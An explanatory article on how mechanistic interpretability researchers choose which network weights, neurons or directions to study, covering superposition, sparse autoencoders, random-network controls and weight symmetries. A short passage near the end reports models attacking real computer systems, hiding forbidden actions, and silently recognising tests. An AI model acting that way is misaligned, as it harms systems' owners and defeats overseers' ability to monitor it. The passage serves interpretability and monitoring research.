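# How researchers choose which parts of a neural network's weights to interpret

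## What weights are and why a choice is needed

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Each weight determines how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Engineers design the network's layout, but training sets the weights by adjusting each one a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones.

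Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internals turn its input into its output. Some of this research examines the weights directly. GPT-2 medium, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has more than 300 million weights, and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) discusses models with trillions. Nobody can inspect them all, so every study of weights starts with a choice of what to look at. Researchers have based that choice on the network's architecture, the size of a weight's effect and the changes made by training, among other things, and the basis they use affects what they find.

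### Weights, activations and directions

As a network processes an input, such as a sentence or picture, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Activations change with each input, whereas weights stay fixed once training has ended. Each layer, or stage of the calculation, produces many activations, which together form a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per activation. A direction in that space is a particular mix of the coordinates, such as three parts of the first to one part of the second. The dot product measures how much of a direction an activation vector contains by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the products.

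Most weights are in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one activation vector into another. The simplest kind has the form W = w rᵀ, where r and w are vectors. For an input x, it computes a single number, r·x, and outputs that number times w. Researchers say that this matrix reads the direction r and writes the direction w. Every other matrix is a sum of such read–write pairs. The weights also form a space with one dimension per weight. A direction in this weight space is a mix of weights in fixed proportions.

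### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Much later work on weights uses the description of this stack in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The description centres on the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

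If we ignore a rescaling step called layer normalisation, layers read from the residual stream and write to it by matrix multiplication. Multiplying an early layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix therefore gives the early layer's direct effect on the later one, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights.

Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and do two separable jobs. A head's query and key matrices combine into a query-key matrix, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, which scores pairs of positions to determine which tokens the head takes information from. Its value and output matrices combine into a value-output matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what the head reads at those tokens and what it writes at the current one. In GPT-2 medium, the residual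 stream has 1,024 dimensions, but each head has a 64-dimensional bottleneck, so it can write in at most 64 independent directions.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and work on each position separately. An MLP layer computes W_out f(W_in x), where f is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one unit in the middle of this calculation, and its activation as the single number that comes out of the nonlinearity. The neuron reads one direction in x, given by its row of W_in. It then multiplies a fixed vector, its column of W_out, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron's output as a constant direction scaled by the context. In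 many newer models a neuron reads two directions and multiplies the results, but its output works the same way. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 MLP layers.

### Superposition

A feature is a recognisable property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or a plural noun in a sentence. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, which makes them harder to interpret than neurons that each represent one feature. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features or circuits than it has dimensions, causing some interference between them.

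Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When the features were usually inactive, the network stored more than two, so they could no longer all be at right angles to each other.

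Suppose the five directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Writing one feature at strength 1 then causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on the other two. The network's last step replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the −0.81s, and a small negative offset before that step can remove the 0.31s. Errors can occur when several features are active together and their false readings add up, but this seldom happens when features are rare.

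The interference also shows up in the weights. If one neuron writes a feature and a later neuron reads the neighbouring feature, the virtual weight between them is about 0.31 even when the two features are unrelated. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists only because circuits share dimensions, and that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Size alone does not distinguish interference weights from other weights, so a list of a network's larger weights may well include some.

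The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but not how much of it large models contain. Cammarata argues that the later layers of InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, were hard to read because of ordinary flaws in the architecture, not superposition.

### Ablation, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To find out whether a component matters, researchers often ablate it (remove it or set it to zero) and see what changes. They usually measure the change in the loss, which is how far off the model's predictions are. For example, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations among those neurons, the loss rose by 2.9%.

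A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction will match one feature, even where no single neuron does. In 2023, researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a transcoder is a sparse network, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore be used in place of the layer's calculation, while an SAE only reconstructs one set of activations.

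### Why nobody can avoid choosing

In 2022 researchers estimated how long it would take to interpret GPT-2 medium by hand. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of read–write pairs in order of strength, and tried to name each direction from the tokens closest to it. They labelled 40 directions in the reading matrix of each of the 24 MLP layers, 960 in all, in about six hours. The model also has 16 attention heads in every layer. Taking 50 directions from each head would give 24 × 16 × 50 = 19,200 directions, which they estimated would take about 100 hours to label. For GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, they estimated about 330 hours for 60,000 directions.

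The hours spent on labelling matter less now that AI systems can do it. Tigges and colleagues, for example, had agents write their neuron descriptions. But faster labelling doesn't remove the choice of the number 50, or the choice to take directions from this decomposition rather than another. Any mix of two directions is itself a direction, so there are infinitely many candidates.

Even a matrix with four weights can be described correctly in more than one way. Suppose it turns two inputs, a and b, into the outputs 3a + b and a + 3b. One analyst takes the inputs one at a time and reports that a goes mainly to the first output and b mainly to the second, with some leakage. Another uses the sum and difference of the inputs, and reports that the matrix contributes 2(a + b) to both outputs, then adds a − b to the first and subtracts it from the second. Both descriptions are exactly right. If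 a measured "cat" and b measured "dog", the first analyst would have found two animals, and the second would have found a general notion of pets and a contrast between the two kinds. Both interpretations sound sensible, and the four weights alone give no reason to prefer one. Evidence would have to come from the rest of the network, for example from which quantities later layers use.

Superposition prevents us from solving this problem as we would in ordinary geometry, by fixing a set of perpendicular axes, one per dimension, and describing everything in terms of them. With superposition, a network may use more directions than it has dimensions.

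Translating weights into a readable form can leave more numbers to read. Elhage and colleagues (2021) multiplied out an attention head's matrices so that they connected tokens directly to tokens. Each entry then had a plain meaning, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single value-output matrix had some 2.5 billion entries. Keeping only what is active at a given moment still leaves too much to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

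### What makes a selection rule principled

A selection rule is a procedure for choosing which components or directions to inspect, stated before any meaning is assigned. An example is "Label the 50 strongest directions of every head." "Look around until something makes sense" doesn't qualify, because two people who follow it will choose different parts, and neither can say which parts they passed over.

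A principled rule is one that a researcher can state in full, including any cut-offs, before reading the results. It also comes with a reason why the network would use what the rule picks. "Label every hundredth neuron" is clear but arbitrary, because it gives no reason to expect anything of those neurons. For the strongest directions of a matrix, the reason might be that they change the matrix's output most for an input of a given length. The reason has to concern the network's own calculation, because a direction can match a real pattern in the text even if no later layer uses it. A principled rule could still be wrong. If removing the chosen directions hurt the model no more than removing the same number of other directions of the same size, that would be evidence against the rule.

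If researchers keep whichever directions look meaningful and set the others aside, no result can count against their method. Suppose a careful labeller sees a theme in only one out of a hundred meaningless word lists. Even if all 19,200 directions in GPT-2 medium's heads were meaningless, that labeller would still find themes in about 192 of their word lists.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this sort of error with a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for their number. The paper describes similar cases from AI, in which SAEs and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of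 networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

Published work often combines a fixed rule with the researchers' own taste. In the one-layer models of their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues looked for triples of tokens that an attention head links. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", the head raises the score of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset". They chose the earlier token because it showed something interesting, then used the largest weights to find the other two. They also linked to full lists of the largest entries, so a reader could check how typical the examples were. The lists are better evidence about the model than the examples, though most people will remember the examples. Browsing freely like this can be useful early in a project, when nobody yet has a hypothesis to test.

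### Why researchers studied weights less than activations

Anyone with a copy of a model can read all its weights, but for years few people did. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found this surprising in *Visualizing Weights*, part of a series of articles on image models that began in 2020. They pointed out that neuroscientists work hard to map which neurons in a brain connect to which, and would very much like to know the strengths of those connections too. Researchers on artificial networks already have the strengths, yet they mostly published pictures of the first layer's weights, which connect directly to the colours of the image, or statistics about large groups of weights.

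A weight between two hidden neurons can't be interpreted without knowing what the neurons respond to, whereas an activation comes with an input that one can look at. Important connections may also run through several layers. To study these, Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights along the path and ignored the nonlinear steps, but they showed how this can mislead. Some neurons detect the boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. An earlier neuron that responds to fine texture excites such a detector in one arrangement and inhibits it in the other. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the two neurons appear unconnected.

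The number of weights was another problem. Voss and colleagues considered only which of a neuron's connections to look at, not which neurons to study, and they generally chose the largest. They said they did not know how much the many small weights mattered, but suspected from polysemantic neurons that they could matter a good deal. They also tried condensing the weights into a few factors, but a factor can mix unrelated things, and it no longer lines up with the points where the network applies its nonlinearity.

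Polysemanticity also meant that the neuron was no longer the obvious unit of study. If two neurons each do several unrelated jobs, the weight between them has no single interpretation. As a result, according to Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, most current tools use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words, and few use neurons.

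Interest in weights has since grown, though researchers still disagree about which units to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through ordinary MLP neurons, which it found to be as sparse a set of units as SAE features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) starts from learned features and follows the strongest weights between them. For one feature, which responds to the word "all", two of the strong connections also appeared when the researchers traced the model's activity on an actual sentence. This is encouraging, but it is a single case. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights into components according to the features that each one reads or writes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights without first choosing a behaviour to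 study. It uses transformers whose training forced most of the weights to zero, which leaves far fewer to choose from.

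## Structure in the data and structure in the computation

A network computes its activations from its inputs, so a pattern in the inputs can show up in the activations even if no later layer uses it. When researchers find a clear pattern in a layer's activations, they may have learned something about the input text or pictures, or something about how the network works. Both kinds of pattern can look equally clear and are easy to confuse.

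### The data view and the computation view

On the data view, a network stretches and rearranges its inputs until patterns that were hard to see in the raw text stand out, and the researcher identifies them. On the computation view, the researcher looks for the parts that the network's later steps use.

In January 2025 a group of interpretability researchers argued that many popular methods find structure in the data, although the people using them wanted to find structure in the computation. They meant any method that explains the activations of one layer in isolation, such as SAEs or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They argued that these methods are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model.

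They suggested a way to make both terms more exact. Features of the activations are the ones that let us describe a layer's activations in as few bits as possible. To find features of the model, we would draw a graph of the whole calculation, with a node for each feature and a line wherever one feature helps to compute another. The model's features are the choice of nodes that makes this graph simplest, with few lines and with separate regions for separate circuits. (A circuit is a group of connected parts that together do one job.)

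The two criteria may often pick the same features. Training rewards a language model for using any pattern that helps it predict the next token, so the model should use many of the patterns in text. But text reflects more relationships in the world than a model of limited size can use.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a related distinction between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. Explanatory faithfulness is one version of mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the steps the network carries out. This criterion rules out explanations that produce the model's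 outputs through different steps. It can't always decide between two descriptions, though, because both can be exactly right, as in the earlier cat and dog example.

### Patterns that later layers may not use

In the simplest of the researchers' four examples, a small network takes two numbers, x and y, and computes something from them, such as their sum. Every pair in its data lies on a complicated curve, but the network doesn't use this relationship between x and y. Its activations still trace out a curve, perhaps a rotated or stretched one, because they depend on x and y. A researcher who finds the curve could easily mistake it for something the network has learned. One way to check would be to test whether the network adds pairs that lie off the curve just as well.

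Comparing two layers doesn't by itself solve this problem. For example, if a layer only rotates the pair (x, y), a transcoder trained to imitate it could cut the curve into short pieces and match each piece to its rotated copy. The transcoder would closely reproduce the layer's output, but it would do so using the curve, which the layer's calculation doesn't use. When a commenter raised this case, the researchers agreed that ordinary transcoders also have this weakness.

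Even if a network uses a curve, an SAE may divide it differently than the network does. For example, an SAE might assign each of its 500 dictionary entries to a short stretch of a curve that winds through ten dimensions, while the network's later layers work with 100 different directions. These directions could be coarser than the SAE's entries along most of the curve, but much finer along the few stretches that matter for the output. Most of the SAE's entries would then match nothing in the network, and the activations of the layer the SAE was trained on wouldn't show which stretches matter. In GPT-2 small, SAEs do find entries that divide up a curve in this way, where the curve represents each token's position in the text.

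In another example, a layer represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read the colour and the shape separately. A dictionary with the entries "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" matches this computation, but it needs two active entries for each object. A dictionary with one entry per object needs only one. Both dictionaries have four entries and can rebuild the activations exactly. Since an SAE's training rewards having few active entries, it will learn the four objects, and adjusting the strength of that reward will probably not change the outcome.

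SAEs don't always learn combinations. Suppose k colours and k shapes were present at once. Describing them separately would take 2k active entries, and describing every combination would take k². With three of each, that is six entries against nine, so a well-tuned SAE would learn colours and shapes separately. But it would do so because this uses fewer active entries, which may not match how later layers use the information. If those layers looked up facts about particular combinations, separate entries would be the wrong choice.

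### Computing x² with ten neurons

The remaining example concerns directions that exist only as by-products of a calculation. Suppose an MLP layer with ten neurons takes a number x between 0 and 10 and has to output roughly x². Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. One solution is:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2 ReLU(x − 9)

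For x = 3, the ten activations are 3, 2, 1 and seven zeros, so the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output is exact at whole numbers and at most 0.25 too high between them.

The layer's output is the dot product of its activation vector with the output weights, w = (1, 2, 2, …, 2), so only the activation vector's component along w affects the rest of the network. Changes in the nine directions perpendicular to w have no effect. For example, raising the first neuron's activation by 2 and lowering the second's by 1 leaves the output unchanged, because 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

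Nothing in the activations identifies w. As x goes from 0 to 10, the activations trace a bent path through the ten dimensions, and this path is the same whatever the output weights are. With output weights of 1, −1 and eight zeros, the same ten neurons would compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. A method that uses only the activations would get identical data from this network and the original, so it couldn't identify the direction that either one uses.

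PCA finds the wrong direction here. If all values of x between 0 and 10 are equally common, PCA's first direction accounts for 96% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a great success. That direction gives the first neuron about 31 times as much weight as the last, because the last neuron is active only when x is above 9, and then only weakly. But the network's output weights give the last neuron twice as much weight as the first, and their direction is about 36 degrees away from PCA's.

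Information from outside the activations solves the problem. We could read w from the output weights, or measure how quickly the output changes with each activation, which gives w for every value of x.

The output weights are an obvious place to look in such a small network, so the researchers described a larger case, in which a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions and writes the results into a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each function needs ten neurons, so the average neuron takes part in 20 functions. Each function occupies its own ten-dimensional subspace of the activation space, and these subspaces must overlap because keeping them apart would take 800,000 dimensions. Perhaps only one direction in each subspace matters to later layers. The output matrix has 400 million entries, and no single row or column isolates one function.

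An SAE on this layer would probably find many directions that belong to some function but are not the one later layers use. These directions would still tend to be active on inputs related to that function's task, so the text that activates them most strongly could look meaningful. The problem might show up only at the next layer, where the directions would seem to interact in very complicated ways. How common this is in large models is an open question. One critic of the argument tentatively thought, based on experience with existing SAEs, that there were too few of these by-products to swamp the useful features.

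### One set of activations, two sets of features

All four examples are compatible with each layer having one correct set of features, even if we can't yet find it. Lucius Bushnaq also questioned whether such a set exists, using an example about animals.

Suppose a language model has a direction for each of a thousand animals, and these directions all lie in a fifty-dimensional space. The fifty dimensions correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, so the direction for "elephant" is also a particular mix of these attributes. Some circuits use the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Other circuits use the attributes: one might connect furry animals with allergies, and another might use the same "size" direction for houses and economies.

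If we describe the activations in terms of animals, the circuits that look up animal facts are simple, but a circuit that reads "size" has a thousand small connections, one to each animal. If we describe them in terms of attributes, the "size" circuit is simple, but every circuit that reads a single animal has fifty connections. Using both lists at once doesn't work either. When the text mentions an elephant, the "elephant" entry accounts for the whole activation vector, and so do the fifty attributes together, so their sum is twice the vector. Halving every entry would correct the total, but a circuit that reads only "elephant" would then appear to get half its input from "elephant" and half from the fifty attributes.

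Critics answered that the attributes are the basic units in this model and an elephant is just a bundle of them, because the model can't represent an elephant apart from the attributes that elephants usually have. Bushnaq replied that some circuits read exactly that bundle, and that a graph drawn in terms of attributes would hide what those circuits do. Any feature is likewise a bundle of neuron activations, but this doesn't make a graph of neurons easy to read. He suggested first splitting the weights into simple circuits, then looking at which directions each circuit reads.

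A related example is a model that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as size and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. An SAE on the later layers would probably find entries for "giraffe" and "elephant", because the requests cluster around those animals. But a list of animals would be a poor guide to how the model draws, because the model would also draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty numbers to suit one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

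One reply was that language models do many different tasks, usually only about one at a time. An SAE's limited dictionary has to cover all of them, so it might not have room for a thousand animals and would have entries for the fifty attributes instead. On this argument, an SAE's tendency to learn overly specific entries depends on the size of the dictionary and the variety of the data, and a drawing model with a single task is an unusually bad case.

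### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If structure in the data passes through a network regardless of what the network has learned, it should also appear in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models. They used models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions:

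- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as each trained matrix;
- a similar random model that kept the trained vectors for tokens at its input and output;
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

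Each SAE's dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, with 32 entries active at a time. The researchers picked 100 entries from each SAE at random and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write an explanation of each from examples of text that activated it. They then gave the same language model the explanation and passages with certain tokens marked, and had it judge whether the entry was active on the marked tokens. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, and perfect judgement scores 1.

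The random models scored much like the trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. In the largest model, results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70m, where random versions scored relatively low. How well the SAEs reconstructed the activations followed a broadly similar pattern, with random models closer to the trained model than to the control. The results held for several dictionary sizes, and for SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million.

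Another test casts more doubt on the explanation scores. Heap and colleagues trained deliberately weak SAEs on Pythia-1b, with a dictionary only twice the size of the activations and only four entries active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones did, but their explanation scores were about the same.

The researchers also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from early layers to late ones, as we would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low, meaning that most entries responded to one token or a few. One entry from an untrained model responded to "trainers" whether the text was about sports shoes or people who train others. Such entries are easy to explain, which helps account for the high scores. Only the trained models had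 entries that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

Heap and colleagues offered two explanations for why SAEs work so well on random networks. One is that language already has sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose an input vector x is a mix of a few active features, x = Dz, where z lists the features' strengths and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few features are active with the same strengths, so an SAE has the same kind of structure to find.

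The other explanation is that random layers add sparse structure. To test it, the researchers made 256-dimensional artificial data from 512 features, with about five active at a time. They passed this data and Gaussian noise, which has no such structure, through a random two-layer MLP. Before the MLP, SAEs could describe the artificial data with far fewer active entries than they needed for the noise. After it, the difference was small, which suggests that a random MLP's outputs are fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random MLP. The researchers left open which explanation matters more in transformers.

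These results show that a high average explanation score is not evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Still, the spread of activity over tokens suggests that SAEs do find more in trained models than in random ones. In an earlier informal test on Pythia-70m, most dictionary entries from a random network had no visible pattern, and the best ones responded to single tokens. The kind of data also matters. SAEs trained on chess-playing transformers did considerably better when the transformer's weights were trained than when they were random. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare tokens and phrases in language often carry their own meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare on the board. Random networks can also serve as a control for many other selection rules.

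### Replies to the argument

A common reply to the January 2025 argument was that we can test whether a model uses a feature by ablating or amplifying it and checking whether the output changes as the feature's label suggests. If the direction reflects only a pattern in the data, the output should not change. A note in the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports in its title that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour, which fits the computation view.

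The researchers agreed that such tests provide some evidence, but they wanted more. To judge the result, we have to know what the output should be after the change. A direction close to the one the network uses will also pass. In the x² layer, moving the activations along the first PCA direction changes the output 81% as much as moving them the same distance along w. An experimenter would conclude that the network uses the PCA direction, although it is 36 degrees away from w.

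Interventions can also give confusing results even when the direction is correct. When two features interfere, adding the first also changes the measured value of the second. To avoid that, we would have to move at right angles to the second direction. So the best direction for detecting a feature may differ from the best one for changing it.

Other critics defended descriptions that divide up the model's representations differently from the way the model does. They argued that an SAE with entries for "red square" and "red circle" still shows that the model represents red things, and that combining the effects of both entries shows how redness affects later layers. The researchers answered that the same defence would work for plain neurons, because neuron activations contain everything in the layer, with no reconstruction error, and every feature is some mix of them. The hard part, they said,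 is finding which mixes the model uses, and a decomposition is supposed to do that. One of the critics replied that knowing which human concepts a model represents would be very valuable even without knowing the exact structure.

The disagreement is partly about what the description is for. The entry "red square" is enough if we only want to know whether a red square is present. But to predict how the model will respond to a red triangle, when red triangles did not appear in its training data, we need to know whether its later layers use colour separately from shape.

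Some readers thought that methods using information from later layers, such as transcoders or SAEs trained to preserve the model's final output, already dealt with the problem. The researchers saw these methods as progress, but argued that if later layers are needed to find the right features, one layer's activations aren't enough. They accepted that their examples were not decisive evidence against studying activations.

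There was also an objection to studying weights. Even if we know every weight of a classifier that distinguishes A from B, we can't judge whether it is safe until we know what A and B are, because identical weights could be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. The researchers' proposal allowed for this, since they suggested using weights either instead of activations or alongside them. The objection also applies more to naming a part than to choosing it. In the x² layer, we can identify w from the weights without any data, but we need the data to know whether x is a price or a temperature.

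Activations can also make important features hard to find. Researchers have found in experiments that activations can be strongly biased towards features that are simple, common or learned early in training. A method that favours the most prominent patterns could therefore miss features that the model depends on.

### Using sparse autoencoders to study data

None of this is a problem for people who want to learn about the data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses SAEs for this purpose. The researchers feed each document into a "reader model", Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest activation of each of the 65,536 entries in its SAE. Most entries have a written label, so the result is a long list of properties that the document may have. The documents can come from any source, including other AI models, because the researchers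 are studying the documents rather than the reader model.

One use of an SAE is to compare two collections of text by finding the entries that are active in a larger share of documents in one than in the other. Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare answers from Grok-4 with those of nine other leading models. When a separate language model checked the differences against the answers, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Asking a language model to compare the texts directly cost two to eight times as much as the SAE method and found smaller differences on average.

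Researchers can also use the method to search for properties that unexpectedly occur together. The researchers hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some, for example, were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others discussed the rules of baseball in slang. The SAE method recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

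The entries can reflect how a text is written as well as what it is about. When the researchers searched for text from a model stuck in a repetitive loop, the SAE method returned a document that repeated itself, while ordinary text embeddings returned one about repetitive loops.

For these purposes, an entry's label only has to describe the text correctly, whether or not Llama's later layers use the entry. Anyone can check the label by reading the text. The choice of SAE still matters, because its training data determine which properties it can detect. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers also tried to group tweets by sentiment and emotion, but the groups didn't match the human labels.

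In one of their case studies, Jiang and colleagues examined a sample of 10,000 of the example prompts and answers used to train the language model Tulu-3. They noticed that entries for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with an entry for "hope" in the answers. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct" in answers to mathematics problems. This pattern in the data didn't show that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, so the researchers tested the model on new prompts. It did produce the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and to some extent even when the problem was about programming. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they used for comparison, never did. The test didn't identify which of Tulu-3's weights are responsible.

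### Useful readouts without a full account of mechanism

Some large research teams have recently put less effort into explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to a more pragmatic approach. Smith and several colleagues described this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as trying to solve problems directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. It now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months.

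Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may no longer be enough to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic has also had to investigate misbehavior by its models, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what information was active in the model when it acted. Explaining the full mechanism has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has been more manageable.

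*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translation method. The method trains two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation vector into a written description and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it.

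This method is designed to reconstruct activations, so the argument about unused patterns applies to it. A description can be accurate about the information in a vector even if no later layer uses that information. The descriptions mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation, which the model can infer from the conversation but may not use in its answer. The training also doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Unused information can still be worth knowing when monitoring a model, but explaining why the model acted as it did requires evidence that the information affected the action.

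Other readouts take later layers into account. Anthropic's Jacobian lens identifies the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers, using Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many token positions, but noisy positions spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, this version was more reliable at finding the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning. The lens still compresses everything after a layer into a matrix, so it can indicate that a concept matters later but not which weights use it.

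## Units fixed by the architecture: symmetries and neurons

Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Training stops at one of these settings, but any of the others would have worked equally well. Before asking which weights use a concept, researchers should therefore rule out any pattern that appears in some of these settings but not in others, because it can't be part of what the network computes. Mathematicians call a change to the weights that preserves the function a symmetry, and some papers on neural networks call it a gauge transformation.

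### Rewritings that keep the function the same

Transformers allow four main kinds of rewriting:

- We can renumber the neurons in an MLP layer, or the heads in an attention layer, as long as each keeps its own weights.
- We can multiply a ReLU neuron's reading weights by a positive number c and divide its writing weights by c.
- We can rotate the residual stream, as long as we rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match.
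- We can change the coordinates that an attention head uses internally for its queries and keys, or for its values.

Renumbering and rescaling make little difference to someone who studies neurons, because each neuron still reads and writes the same directions. Rescaling changes only the lengths of its weight vectors. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input doubles its output, and halving its writing weights cancels this. Ranking neurons by the size of their reading weights is therefore unreliable, since rescaling could put any neuron at the top.

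Many newer models have gated neurons, which take two readings of their input, apply a nonlinear function (the gate) to one, and multiply the results. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that we can rescale the other reading by c and the neuron's output weights by 1/c without changing what the network computes. This also works when c is −1, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is only a convention.

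Rotating the residual stream takes more preparation. Many models use RMSNorm, a form of layer normalisation that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so we can rotate before or after this step and get the same result, as *ARO* (2026) notes. Models usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. The gains would break the symmetry, but we can fold them into the next matrix by multiplying each of its reading weights by the matching gain. If we leave the gains in place, as *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) does, we can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

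Coordinate 300 of the residual stream therefore has no special role in the calculation, and any other direction would serve equally well as an axis. We can still study directions defined by the weights, such as the direction that a neuron writes. If we rotate the stream, this direction and the direction that a later neuron reads both rotate with it, so their dot product, which is the virtual weight between the neurons, stays the same.

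Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, proved that, except at unusual settings of the weights, the only symmetries of this kind in attention layers are reorderings of the heads and changes of coordinates inside each head. They tested this on GPT-2 models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion weights. Rewriting the weights in these ways preserved the outputs up to rounding error, while other rewritings caused large errors.

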